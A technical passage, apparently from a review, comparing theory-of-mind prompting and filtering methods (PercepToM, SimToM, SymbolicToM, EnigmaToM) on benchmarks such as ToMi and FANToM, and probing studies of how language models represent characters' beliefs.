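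Llama 3 did worse with PercepToM than with any of the alternatives, including answering directly. It also labelled these stories least accurately of the five models, at 71.8 percent. With PercepToM, GPT-4o scored one point higher than when answering directly but seven points lower than with chain of thought. Incorrect labels explain both results, since Llama 3 scored 98.0 percent and GPT-4o 99.3 percent when Jung and colleagues supplied correct labels.

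A model's score also depends on which sentences it mislabels. GPT-4o labelled slightly more sentences correctly than Mixtral and clearly more than Claude 3 Sonnet, but scored lower than both. A wrong label on the sentence where the object moves can decide the answer, while one on the sentence about a character's preferred sweatshirt has no effect. GPT-4o could also answer almost every question from the full story by reasoning step by step, so an unreliable filter could do little but lower its score.

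PercepToM was the best method for all five models on FANToM. GPT-4o's rise from 1.7 to 56.6 is the most impressive result in the paper, and its score with PercepToM was also more than double its chain-of-thought score. Jung and colleagues describe the gains on FANToM's false-belief questions as large for every model, which overstates the gains of the lowest-scoring models. Mixtral rose only from 1.5 to 3.5, and Claude 3 Sonnet still failed more than nine question sets in ten. Results for true beliefs were more mixed on both benchmarks.

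System 2 Attention was a poor substitute. On ToMi it helped three models and hurt two, and on FANToM it never scored above 3.7. The event that has to be removed is relevant to the story, as the milk swap was in the latte story. A rewrite of the boots story that kept Ella's move but cut details about who was where would leave the model worse off than the original.

System 2 Attention looks for different sentences than PercepToM does, and it has the model rewrite the text, whereas PercepToM uses a program to select from it. Comparing PercepToM with SimToM comes closer to isolating the second difference, because both look for what the character perceived.

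### Rule against rewriting

Jung and colleagues tested SimToM on four of their models, using the same ToMi stories. PercepToM scored higher than SimToM on false beliefs with three of them: 100.0 percent against 87.3 with GPT-4 Turbo, 96.4 against 66.0 with Mixtral, and 91.5 against 45.0 with GPT-4o. SimToM scored slightly higher with Llama 3, at 77.0 percent against 74.4.

SimToM's 45.0 percent with GPT-4o looks oddly low, at half of what the same model scored by answering directly. Jeon and Lee later ran GPT-4o on the ToMi questions that Wilf and colleagues had used, and it scored 88.1 percent both with SimToM and by answering directly. The conditions weren't identical, since Jeon and Lee gave the model the two containers as options, while Jung and colleagues asked for the object's location in a sentence. Still, a gap of 46 points in one test and none in the other suggests that something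 about Jung and colleagues' set-up didn't suit SimToM.

On all six models where Jeon and Lee could run both SimToM and PercepToM, the two methods scored within about three points of each other on ToMi's false-belief questions. Jeon and Lee had added SimToM's rules about rooms to PercepToM's labelling prompt, which may have narrowed the gap. Extracting by rule seems to have helped little in that test, perhaps because the model has the same difficulty deciding who perceived a sentence whether it writes down a name or deletes the sentence.

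On BigToM, SimToM outscored PercepToM for five of the six models. With GPT-3.5, SimToM scored 70.4 percent on false beliefs, chain of thought 56.1 and PercepToM 45.7. The prompts probably explain much of the gap between SimToM and PercepToM, because SimToM's prompt directs the model to the sentence about what the character noticed, while PercepToM's prompt still included the assumption that characters perceive everything in their location.

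Jung and colleagues criticised SimToM for relying on instructions tailored to each benchmark, and presented PercepToM as more general. Their criticism is fair for SimToM's BigToM prompt, but PercepToM's prompt also contains an assumption about its stories. Jeon and Lee's scores suggest how much performance can drop when that assumption is false. Using PercepToM on stories with inattentive characters would require a different rule.

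### How the gains held up in later tests

Jeon and Lee's results on ToMi favour PercepToM over chain of thought more clearly than the original results do. PercepToM scored 5 to 25 points higher on false beliefs with all six models. With GPT-3.5, however, the extra rules may account for much of that lead, because chain of thought scored 78.8 percent once its prompt contained similar rules, close to PercepToM's 79.7 percent.

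The large gains on FANToM shrink when each question is scored separately. In Jeon and Lee's test, GPT-4o answered 79.4 percent of FANToM's false-belief questions correctly with PercepToM, 76.8 percent with chain of thought, and 52.5 percent when asked directly. Jung and colleagues used a wider range of question types, so the two tests measure somewhat different things. But a small improvement in accuracy on each question can raise the set:ALL score a lot, because set:ALL requires every answer in a set to be correct.

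GPT-3.5, which Jung and colleagues had excluded, did much worse on these conversations, answering 25.3 percent of the false-belief questions correctly with PercepToM and 49.1 percent with chain of thought. In Jung and colleagues' test, it had correctly labelled 87.7 percent of the utterances in FANToM's false-belief cases, so fairly accurate labelling doesn't guarantee good answers.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) also found smaller gains when, in *EnigmaToM*, they rebuilt PercepToM from its published prompts and tested it on seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Compared with direct answering, it raised accuracy by an average of about 1.4 points on ToMi, 3.3 on Hi-ToM and 2.7 on FANToM. Across the 21 comparisons, results ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 9.2. These figures average true-belief and false-belief questions together, so they could hide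 bigger gains on false beliefs and losses elsewhere. Xu and colleagues, like Jeon and Lee, were testing PercepToM as a rival to their own methods.

Xu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that listing perceivers gets harder as stories grow longer or more complicated. But length can't be the whole explanation, because models labelled FANToM's conversations more accurately than ToMi's much shorter stories. In a conversation, a model only has to track when people join and leave. In ToMi, it also has to track several rooms and identify who perceives a statement about someone's preferences, such as their taste in sweatshirts.

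### When the labels aren't valid JSON

The string match needs output that a program can read. If the model leaves out a bracket or adds a paragraph of explanation, the program may be unable to read the labels, even if they are correct. Jung and colleagues' prompt therefore asks for only the JSON and forbids any explanation.

The smallest model that Jeon and Lee tested, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, failed to produce valid JSON for over 95 percent of the questions, and they left its PercepToM results out. SimToM asks for ordinary sentences, so they could test the same model with it, but its score of 48.2 percent on ToMi's false-belief questions was no better than guessing. Jeon and Lee obtained PercepToM scores for the other models they tried, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so such frequent formatting failures may be limited to older small models.

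It is harder to tell whether the format also does harm when the JSON is valid. Jung and colleagues chose JSON because it is easy to read by program, and cite work in which it improved what models wrote. Jeon and Lee cite research in which strict formats made models reason worse, and argue that methods like PercepToM lose accuracy for this reason. Neither team tested this directly by comparing labels in JSON with the same labels in plain sentences. The ban on explanations could reduce accuracy just as much, since it stops the model from reasoning in writing about who was in the room before it gives its list.

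## Why unseen events mislead a model that knows who saw them

Jung and colleagues designed PercepToM because a model can correctly list who perceived every event in a story and still get the false-belief question wrong.

Jung and colleagues gave models ToMi stories as a JSON list that paired each sentence with the correct list of characters who perceived the event. In the story about Lucas and the boots, the sentence in which Ella moves them to the pantry was labeled only with Ella's name. The model then had to say where Lucas would look, in one sentence and without explanation. It only needed to find the last sentence labeled with Lucas's name that gave the boots' location.

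In a second condition, PercepToM's program used the same correct labels to delete every sentence describing something Lucas did not perceive, and the model answered from the remaining sentences. The table compares the scores on ToMi's false-belief questions, in percent, with those for the ordinary story.

| Model | Story without labels | Whole story with correct labels | Perceived context only |
|---|---|---|---|
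| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7 | 60.7 | 97.0 |

Every model scored at least 97 percent when given only the perceived context. When given the whole story with labels showing who perceived what, the models averaged 58 percent, compared with 67 percent without labels. Llama 3 accounts for that drop, as the other four averaged 64 percent with or without labels.

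On FANToM's conversations, GPT-4o's set:ALL score for false beliefs was 0.6 with the labelled conversation and 57.1 with the perceived context. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 2.8 to 33.6. Mixtral's fell from 4.5 to 3.9, so the unseen remarks can't have been its main obstacle.

### Why the correlations add little

Jung and colleagues found no significant link between labelling accuracy and accuracy on the belief questions, but they did find that models that do better on the labelled stories also do better on those questions. This would suggest that the second step, perception-to-belief inference, is what holds models back.

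The numbers are too weak to support that. On ToMi's false-belief questions, the published scores give a correlation of 0.58 with accuracy on the labelled stories and 0.52 with labelling accuracy. These are nearly the same, and neither reaches the roughly 0.71 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level with only eight models.

The correlations between ordinary and labelled conversations in FANToM are higher, at over 0.6, but still below 0.71. For false beliefs, they also depend on tiny differences in score, because no model scored above 1.7 percent on the ordinary conversations. The two versions also use the same questions, so a badly worded question would lower both scores. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the shared questions probably explain the correlation. The comparison in the table is better evidence because it changes the input but not the model or the questions.

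### Inhibition and its rivals

Jung and colleagues explain the gap between the last two columns in terms of inhibitory control, the ability to block out irrelevant stimuli while pursuing a goal. Psychologists have linked this ability closely to the development of theory of mind in children. A child who saw the ball go into the box has to set that aside to answer for Sally. On this reading, a language model has to set aside the sentence about the pantry to answer for Lucas, and often fails. From here on, "inhibition" means only that a model answers correctly even though events unknown to the agent are still in the prompt, whatever happens inside the model.

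ToMi's true-belief questions count against the alternative explanation that any extra text distracts the model, whether or not the character perceived it. Replacing the labelled story with the perceived context shortens the prompt for those questions too, yet accuracy fell for four of the five models, with GPT-4o dropping from 85.4 to 66.0 percent. System 2 Attention, which removes irrelevant text but can leave unseen events in place, also gave mixed results on ToMi. On FANToM, however, the shorter prompt raised the true-belief scores of all five models, and Mixtral's went from 1.0 to 22.4. Extra text in general may well be part of the problem in long conversations.

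The labels themselves could also reduce accuracy, and with Llama 3 they almost certainly did. Its score fell from 80.3 to 32.0 percent when Jung and colleagues added correct labels. Both the labelled and unlabelled stories include Ella's move to the pantry, so the presence of an unseen event can't explain the fall. On true-belief questions, the labels raised Llama 3's accuracy from 45.4 to 81.0 percent. These changes suggest that the labelled format made the model more likely to name the object's current location, whether or not that was the right answer.

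So Llama 3's jump from 32.0 to 98.0 percent, the most striking in the table, is poor evidence for inhibition. Claude 3 Sonnet provides better evidence. With and without labels, it did well on true beliefs but badly on false ones, and it improved on false beliefs only when the unseen events were removed.

Even for Claude, the two conditions differ in more than the extraction of the perceived context, which Jung and colleagues describe as the only difference. The perceived context is also given in ordinary sentences, under a line saying that Lucas knows about these scenes, while the labelled story is given as JSON. A stricter test, which they do not report, would keep the JSON and delete only the entries without Lucas's name.

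A third possibility is that the models can't work out what follows from the labels. Deleting the unseen events removes the need for that inference, but it also removes the event that might lead a model to answer "the pantry", so a high score on the perceived context fits both explanations. With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 88.0 percent on the unlabelled story, against 38.4 percent when it had correct labels and had to answer at once. It could evidently work out the right belief without labels and with Ella's move still in the story, which suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in answering without written reasoning. Later methods test this further by keeping the unseen event in the prompt and stating who does not know about it.

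### Finding beliefs inside the model

When a model answers "the pantry", its score doesn't show whether it lost track of Lucas's belief or represented the belief but failed to use it. Some researchers have looked at models' internal states to find out.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activations, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict a fact from the activations, then the activations contain information about that fact. Researchers test whether the model uses this information by changing the activations and checking whether the model's answer changes.

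Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did both with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They gave it BigToM stories, such as the one about Noor and the milk, each followed by a statement like "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They then trained probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could predict whether it was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but some in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy. Mistral-7B answered only 33 percent of the false-belief questions correctly, so it contained more information about Noor's belief than its answers showed.

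Next they pushed the activations in the direction that the probes associated with "Noor believes this, and it is false." Accuracy on false-belief questions rose to 66 percent, while accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95 to 85 percent. Pushing in a random direction had no effect, and neither did strengthening the signal for Noor's belief alone. Weakening the signal for the facts, however, raised false-belief accuracy to 49 percent. This pattern fits the idea that information about reality crowds out the belief.

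The same intervention on a second model, DeepSeek-7B, shows that accuracy on false beliefs can be misleading on its own. That accuracy rose from 47 to 74 percent, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73 to 63 percent, and the share of stories for which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. The intervention had mostly replaced one bias with another. It did improve Mistral-7B, where that share rose from 31 to 58 percent.

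In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to models of different sizes and found that larger and fine-tuned models represent beliefs better. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could still damage those representations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such rewording mainly affects how models represent other people's beliefs, while their representation of the actual facts stays fairly stable. If so, the facts are more likely to determine the answer when they conflict with someone's belief. The ability to track other people's beliefs seems to come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a few attention heads in the small model Pythia-1B that support answers about such beliefs and form as that ability emerges.

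### How a statement about who saw what reaches the answer

Probes show that a belief is represented somewhere in the model, but not how the model arrives at it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how models do this, mainly in Llama 3 70B, which Jung and colleagues also tested. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Some versions also state whether each can observe the other's actions. The model must say what Bob believes the cup contains, and the right answer is "unknown" if he couldn't see Carla.

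The researchers ran the model on two related stories and copied activations from one run into the other. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model answered the questions about all of them correctly before any activations were copied. They found that the model marks each character, object and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. At the end of the question, the model first retrieves the position of the right drink and later the word for it.

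Prakash and colleagues tested a model on two stories. In the original story, beer came first and coffee second, and the answer was coffee. In the other story, the answer was tea, which came first. When they copied the final token's activations from the other story into the original between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to beer. Beer was not the right answer in either story, so the copied activations must have represented something like "the first drink". After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

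Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback, and the sentence about who can observe whom triggers another one. When they replaced that sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 with those from a story where Bob can see Carla, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink in Carla's cup. From layer 31 onward, they got this effect by replacing the question's activations instead. In the layers between, they had to replace both. The information about what Bob could see evidently moves from the sentence to the question around those layers. It is uncertain exactly what moves, but they suspect it is the marker for Carla, which would lead the model to her drink.

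### Choosing between the belief and the facts

In Prakash and colleagues' stories, a character who misses an event doesn't know about it but holds no false belief as a result. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied cases where a belief conflicts with the facts. They tested versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true.

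Steele and colleagues first looked for the part of the activations that determines which colour the model names. Swapping in that part from another example made the model name that example's colour. The part they found using questions about belief also worked on questions about reality, and vice versa, with 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect. This part, which they call a value slot, doesn't distinguish what Anna thinks the colour is from what it really is.

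The separation happens at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router. They copied activations into it from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the object to be, where it would otherwise have given the real one. Copying activations from a sentence about reality changed the answer from Anna's colour to the real one. Both interventions worked in all 90 test cases for each model, and the other object's colour never appeared in the answer. The copied activations therefore determined whether the model gave Anna's colour or the real one, but did not supply the colour.

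Removing the router for beliefs cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 95.6 percent to zero. The model gave the real colour instead, which is a reality error. Removing the router for reality had the opposite effect, cutting accuracy on questions of fact from 100 to 2.2 percent, so the model does not simply answer with the facts whenever part of it is removed.

Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that a model has to infer. In their test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99 percent of cases, even though both events were in the prompt each time. Small models can therefore handle an unseen event when the prompt includes a short, plain sentence about who saw what. However, the test used rigid templates with a handful of colours, so success on it doesn't guarantee success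 on a twelve-sentence ToMi story.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether the mechanism has anything to do with minds. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it. A third version uses Python code in which a second variable is either a copy of a list, which keeps its old value when the original changes, or another name for the same list, which changes too.

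Sahin and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time between paired prompts, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. Heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether Alice's belief, the photograph or the copied list still matched the current state of the world. Other heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When both the answer and whether there was a match changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects from changing them separately, with a correlation of 0.98. The same division between heads appeared in Gemma-2-27B.

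Largely the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks. To test whether the signals were interchangeable, Sahin and colleagues used the signal from one task to steer answers in another. They measured the effect in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. On questions about Alice, the signal from belief stories shifted the model's preference between the two locations by 20.9 logits, the one from photographs by 23.2, and the one from code by 15.6. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On code, the signals from beliefs and photographs had less than two fifths of the effect of code's own signal.

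The effects on answers were much smaller. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues added the difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts to the activations just before the last retrieval heads. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 92.9 to 64.4 percent, while a control direction made from shuffled labels lowered it to 78.2 percent. Subtracting the difference from false-belief prompts shifted the heads' attention towards the truck's current location, but accuracy fell only from 96.9 to 94.2 percent, about as much as with a random direction. So the signal influences the answer, but removing it at that point rarely produces a reality error.

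All of these stories have two possible answers, so a signal that the belief is out of date is enough to pick the right one, much as the perceptual access rule lets a child pass the test with two containers. Sahin and colleagues say that stories with three or more possible answers are needed to show whether the signal identifies a particular stored location or only favors one of two answers over the other.

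### What this explains about filtering

The internal findings suggest why filtering works. The full story contains two possible answers, the cupboard and the pantry, and the model has to use information about who saw what to choose between them. The perceived context mentions only the cupboard, so the model doesn't have to choose.

The findings fit the word "inhibition" less well. Steele et al. and Sahin et al. describe a process that selects one of two stored values, with no sign that the model has to suppress the other. Zhu et al. helped a model by weakening its signal for the facts, which is closer to suppression, but the model may not do anything similar by itself.

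None of these studies compared a full story with a filtered one, and none used Jung and colleagues' labelled stories. Prakash and colleagues examined only questions that the model answered correctly, so their account describes how belief tracking works when it succeeds. It can't explain what goes wrong in Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights are not public.

Llama 3 70B scored 92.3 percent on Prakash and colleagues' stories when a plain sentence stated who could observe whom, but 32.0 percent on ToMi's false-belief stories with correct labels in JSON. The first task was easier because its stories had two events and the prompt spelled out when a character forms a belief. Still, the first result shows that the model can use information about who saw what. Repeating the visibility experiments on the labelled stories it gets wrong would show whether the labels never affect how it processes the question,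 or do affect it but are outweighed by the object's current location.

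## Recording each character's beliefs outside the model

SimToM and PercepToM both rely on the language model to work out what each character knows. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method, SymbolicToM, that does most of this work in a separate program. The program reads a story one sentence at a time and records what each character believes. The language model receives only the part of the story that matches the relevant record, and the model needs no extra training.

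### One graph for each point of view

The record is a set of graphs in which points stand for people, objects, containers and rooms, and links stand for relations such as "is in". One graph holds the actual state of the world. Another holds each character's beliefs, and there is also one for each chain of characters, such as what Bob thinks Alice thinks. The user sets the maximum chain length, which was two characters in all the experiments.

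In one example, Alice leaves some celery in a basket and goes out, and Bob, who is still in the room, moves it to a box. The graphs end up like this:

| Graph | Location of the celery |
|---|---|
| Actual state | Box |
| Bob | Box |
| Alice | Basket |
| What Bob thinks Alice thinks | Basket |
| What Alice thinks Bob thinks | Basket |

For each new sentence, the program goes through four steps:

1. A small model trained to spot contradictions finds the links in the actual-state graph that the sentence makes false, here "the celery is in the basket".
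2. A language model states the result of the action ("The celery is in the box"), and a parser turns that into a new link.
3. The program looks for witnesses. It counts every character who is connected to the new link by any path through the graph. Bob is in the room, the room contains the box, and so Bob is a witness.
4. It deletes the outdated links. This comes last because deleting a link earlier could disconnect someone who did witness the event.

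The program then updates a character's graph only if that character is a witness, and a chain's graph only if everyone in the chain is. Alice missed the move, so her own graph and the graphs for both chains that include her stay the same.

A character can also learn things that no sentence describes, such as by walking into a room and seeing what is there, so the program copies everything connected to a witness in the actual-state graph into that witness's own graph. If this rule were taken literally, Alice would learn what is in the box as soon as she came back, even though the containers in these stories are opaque.

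### From a belief question to a question of fact

Each link stores the sentence it came from. To answer "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", the program picks out the names in order (Bob, then Alice), retrieves the graph for that chain, and collects its sentences in their original order and wording. An optional last filter keeps only the sentences whose links involve something named in the question. The program also rewrites the question as "Where is the celery?"

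SimToM and PercepToM remove the events Sally did not see, but the language model must still answer where she will look. SymbolicToM also removes the belief from the question, so its scores mostly measure how well the program tracks the story.

### Results on ToMi and on altered stories

Sclar and colleagues tested nine models on 100 ToMi questions of each type. They also wrote three new sets of 100 stories and ran them only once, after they had finished developing the method. Each story in the first set joins two false-belief episodes involving the same two people. Stories in the second set have three people who all play a part, and those in the third move one object through four containers. The table shows scores in percent for five of the models, without and with SymbolicToM. The ToMi columns cover false-belief questions only.

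| Model | ToMi, first-order | ToMi, second-order | Two episodes | Three people | Four containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73 → 94 | 64 → 89 | 58 → 100 | 62 → 100 | 97 → 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66 → 95 | 9 → 87 | 1 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 48 → 99 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 25 → 96 | 26 → 90 | 20 → 92 | 25 → 91 | 39 → 90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 67 → 86 | 77 → 62 | 26 → 78 | 36 → 84 | 37 → 84 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 18 → 80 | 56 → 78 | 86 → 76 | 51 → 96 | 68 → 100 |

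Across all nine models, SymbolicToM raised 17 of the 18 false-belief scores on ToMi and 26 of the 27 scores on the new stories. GPT-3.5's rise from almost zero to 100 overstates the improvement, because without SymbolicToM its responses were often refusals on the grounds that the story didn't contain the information.

The only loss on ToMi, with LLaMA 13B on second-order questions, seems to come from the optional filter. Without it, the model scored 96 percent. GPT-4 also did better without the filter, answering 100 percent of first-order questions and 98 percent of second-order questions correctly. The filter helped other models.

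As a side effect, removing text lowered Flan-T5-XXL's accuracy on questions about where an object really is from 63 to 13 percent. When the shortened story mentioned only one container, the model tended to name the room instead, which is not a valid answer in ToMi.

Sclar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples. It averaged 98.5 percent on ToMi, but scored 51, 68 and 32 percent on the three sets of new stories. It had evidently learned the usual order of ToMi's events and little about who knows what. SymbolicToM is not trained on ToMi, so it does not learn that order.

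### How far the rules depend on ToMi

The new stories still use ToMi's six kinds of sentence, such as someone entering a room or moving an object. Sclar and colleagues tested different wording separately, using paraphrases such as "slithered into" for "entered". SymbolicToM still improved the models' answers to belief questions, but by less than before, because the contradiction detector missed links it should have removed and the parser extracted wrong ones. Trained systems also did worse, and one that other researchers had designed for this kind of story lost 54 points on average.

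They had first repaired ToMi. In one of its stories, Ethan leaves a front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver, still in the yard, moves an object to another container. When the object was a hat and the container a box, 80 percent of the 20 people they asked gave the answer marked correct in ToMi about where Ethan thinks the object is. With an apple and a pantry, only 20 percent did, presumably because people expect a pantry to be in the kitchen, where Ethan would see it. The repair added the sentences that state where each container is, which later tests of ToMi also use.

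The program assumes that a story is told in chronological order and that everyone in a place witnesses whatever happens there. Both assumptions would cause problems with other kinds of stories. The second is reasonable for a cellar, but Sclar and colleagues note that being in the USA doesn't make Anne a witness to everything that happens there. The program also recognises questions by their fixed phrasing, though in informal trials GPT-3 could rewrite questions to match. Jung and colleagues did not run the pipeline on FANToM's conversations because they judged it too closely fitted to ToMi.

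The witness rule also explains the two errors that Jung and colleagues had to correct in SymbolicToM's draft perceiver labels. "Olivia loves the skirt" adds a link between Olivia and the skirt. James and Lily are in the same room, so a path connects them to the skirt and the program counts them as witnesses to Olivia's private opinion. When the program reads "The slacks is in the pantry", it hasn't yet linked the pantry to a room, so no path leads from the slacks to any person and it lists no witnesses.

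Neither error necessarily makes an answer wrong. None of the questions are about Olivia's tastes, and once the next sentence places the pantry in a room, the copying rule gives everyone there the slacks' location too. When Jung and colleagues ran SymbolicToM with the same five models they had used to test PercepToM, each model scored 97.7 percent on ToMi's false-belief questions, compared with an average of 91.2 percent for PercepToM. Nearly all of the models answered every true-belief question correctly. The identical false-belief scores suggest that the few misses came from something the models shared, either the program's selections or the answer key.

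### EnigmaToM and its knowledge base

SymbolicToM needs more graphs as the chains get longer. With *m* characters and questions up to order *k*, the number of possible chains is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{m!}{(m-i)!}$$

For a Hi-ToM story with five characters, this approach takes up to 25 graphs for second-order questions and 205 for fourth-order ones. Xu and colleagues designed EnigmaToM to need only six, one for the actual events and one for each character. The larger counts are worst cases, since Sclar and colleagues had pointed out that a program could read the questions first and build only the graphs they require.

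EnigmaToM takes a story or conversation with questions about it, and uses a standard name-recognition model to find the characters' names. In one of its test stories, Benjamin, Abigail and Emily are in a crawlspace, where a cupboard contains a t-shirt. Abigail leaves, Emily moves the t-shirt to a basket, and Abigail returns. The language model lists up to five things that matter for the questions, and which of their properties to follow, such as the t-shirt's location. A knowledge base called Enigma then gives each thing's state after every event. After Emily's move, for example, the basket contains the t-shirt and the cupboard is empty.

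The method adds most of these states to the story as extra sentences, which Xu and colleagues call knowledge injection. It uses the characters' locations for masking, which hides each event that a character was not there to perceive. For Abigail, masking hides Emily's move and the sentences added to it, so in her version of the story the t-shirt is still in the cupboard even after she comes back. For a chain of characters, the program applies their masks one after another. The language model then rewrites the question as a first-order one, guided by five examples, and answers it from what is left of the story.

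Enigma has two versions. Xu and colleagues trained the first, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 25,600 changes of state that people had annotated in how-to articles. The second is the language model under test, prompted to list the states itself. The table averages the published scores over seven models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o. These scores count each question separately and combine false-belief questions with other types.

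| Method | ToMi | Hi-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.5 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Chain of thought | 70.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| PercepToM | 74.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| EnigmaToM, trained version | 80.8 | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| EnigmaToM, prompted version | 80.8 | 59.3 | 46.9 |
| Masking without injection | 82.3 | 61.0 | 54.7 |
| Injection without masking | 65.5 | 40.9 | 46.2 |

Which version of EnigmaToM does best depends on the benchmark. The trained version scores highest on conversations, but on Hi-ToM it improves on direct answering by only three points, compared with 13 for the prompted version. Training a 70-billion-parameter version of Enigma raised scores on ToMi but lowered them on FANToM. The trained model's descriptions of the conversations were more than three times as long, and a smaller share of them were accurate.

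The last two rows show that masking accounts for nearly all of the gain. Masking alone scores higher than both full versions on ToMi and Hi-ToM. Leaving out the injected knowledge lowers the average FANToM score by less than one point, mostly because of a single model, although Xu and colleagues call that knowledge indispensable for FANToM. Their breakdown by question order shows far larger drops, which are hard to reconcile with these averages.

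Injection alone did worse than the untouched story on all three benchmarks. The added sentences describe events that the character missed, so they may have made the wrong answer more prominent. The questions may also have stayed in their rewritten form in this test. "Where does William think the melon is?" can replace a third-order question only after masking, because the two questions have different answers in the full story.

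Rewriting the nested questions may also account for some of EnigmaToM's lead, because PercepToM and the simpler prompts received those questions unchanged. The small number of graphs is a poor measure of the total computation. In its general form, the method queries Enigma about every tracked property after every event. A typical Hi-ToM story has about 26 events, so tracking five properties would take around 130 queries before the model receives the question.

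SymbolicToM and EnigmaToM run the same steps on every question, even when the question doesn't need them. In *Agentic-ToM* (2025), Sarangi, Talele and Salam instead give the model tools for taking a character's perspective and let it choose when to call them. The amount of computation then varies with the number of calls, and the tools can help only if the model first identifies that a question depends on someone's limited view.

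### Inferring beliefs from what people do

All these records start from a text that reveals who was present. Outside such stories, an observer often knows only what information reached a person and how the person acted. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of evidence, from surveys of people who lived through wildfires in the United States. The task resembles BigToM's "backward belief" items.

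Their graphs link beliefs to one another, where SymbolicToM's link objects to places. Each point is a statement that the person may or may not believe, such as "my home is in danger", and the wildfire model has six of them. The links record which beliefs tend to strengthen or weaken each other. At each time step *t*, the model assigns a probability to every combination of beliefs:

$$P(\mathbf{b}_t) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \phi_i(b_{t,i}) + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}(b_{t,i}, b_{t,j})\Big)$$

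Here $\mathbf{b}_t$ assigns yes or no to each of the six beliefs. The first sum measures how well each belief fits the latest information and the person's earlier beliefs, and the second measures how well each pair of beliefs fits together. Both sums use the internal activations of a language model that the researchers leave unchanged. For each belief, they prompt the model once as if the person had held it a moment earlier and once as if the person had not, then weight each result by how likely its assumption is.

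The system's training data include what each person learned and did, but not what they believed. Training adjusts the system so that the beliefs it infers make the person's actions likely. It also keeps those beliefs close to the ones the system would have predicted without data on the action. This second requirement lets the system predict what new people will do from only the information they receive.

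On the wildfire data, the system correctly predicted 92 percent of final evacuation decisions and 86 percent of intermediate steps, averaged over six underlying language models. Prompting the same models directly gave 68 percent on final decisions and 28 percent on intermediate steps, barely above chance with four options. Five of the six directly prompted models scored exactly as well on final decisions as they would have by predicting the same decision for everybody. The best results from any rival method were 87 percent on final decisions and 68 percent on intermediate steps. The comparison favours Chen and colleagues' system, though, because it learned from the behaviour of people in these fires and the directly prompted models did not.

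Predicting actions well doesn't prove that the inferred beliefs are right, so the researchers compared these with survey participants' ratings of their own beliefs. For most of the six beliefs, the system's inferences followed the ratings more closely than the rival methods' inferences did. Removing the links between beliefs hardly affected the match for individual beliefs, but it made the system worse at reproducing which beliefs rise and fall together.

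Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system's advantage is small on standard tests. With Llama 3 70B, it answered 96.6 percent of BigToM's belief questions correctly, compared with 81.2 percent for direct answering, but on questions about actions it scored 87 percent and direct answering scored 88. SimToM scored lower than direct answering on the belief questions with all five models they tried, in one case by more than 50 points. A gap that large suggests their version of SimToM did not suit the questions.

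The system also takes far more work to set up than a filter. Someone has to decide in advance which beliefs matter and collect records of how people behaved. The number of combinations doubles with each added belief, from 64 for six beliefs to 32,768 for 15. Chen and colleagues found that about 15 beliefs was the practical limit without approximation.

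## Beliefs about other people's beliefs

SymbolicToM can answer a question about what Bob thinks Alice thinks because it keeps a separate graph for that pair. SimToM keeps no such record. It filters the story once, for one character, which can go wrong when a question involves two. Here is a short example:

1. Anna and Ben are in the kitchen, and the keys are in the drawer.
2. Anna leaves.
3. Ben moves the keys to the basket.
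4. Ben leaves.
5. Anna comes back.
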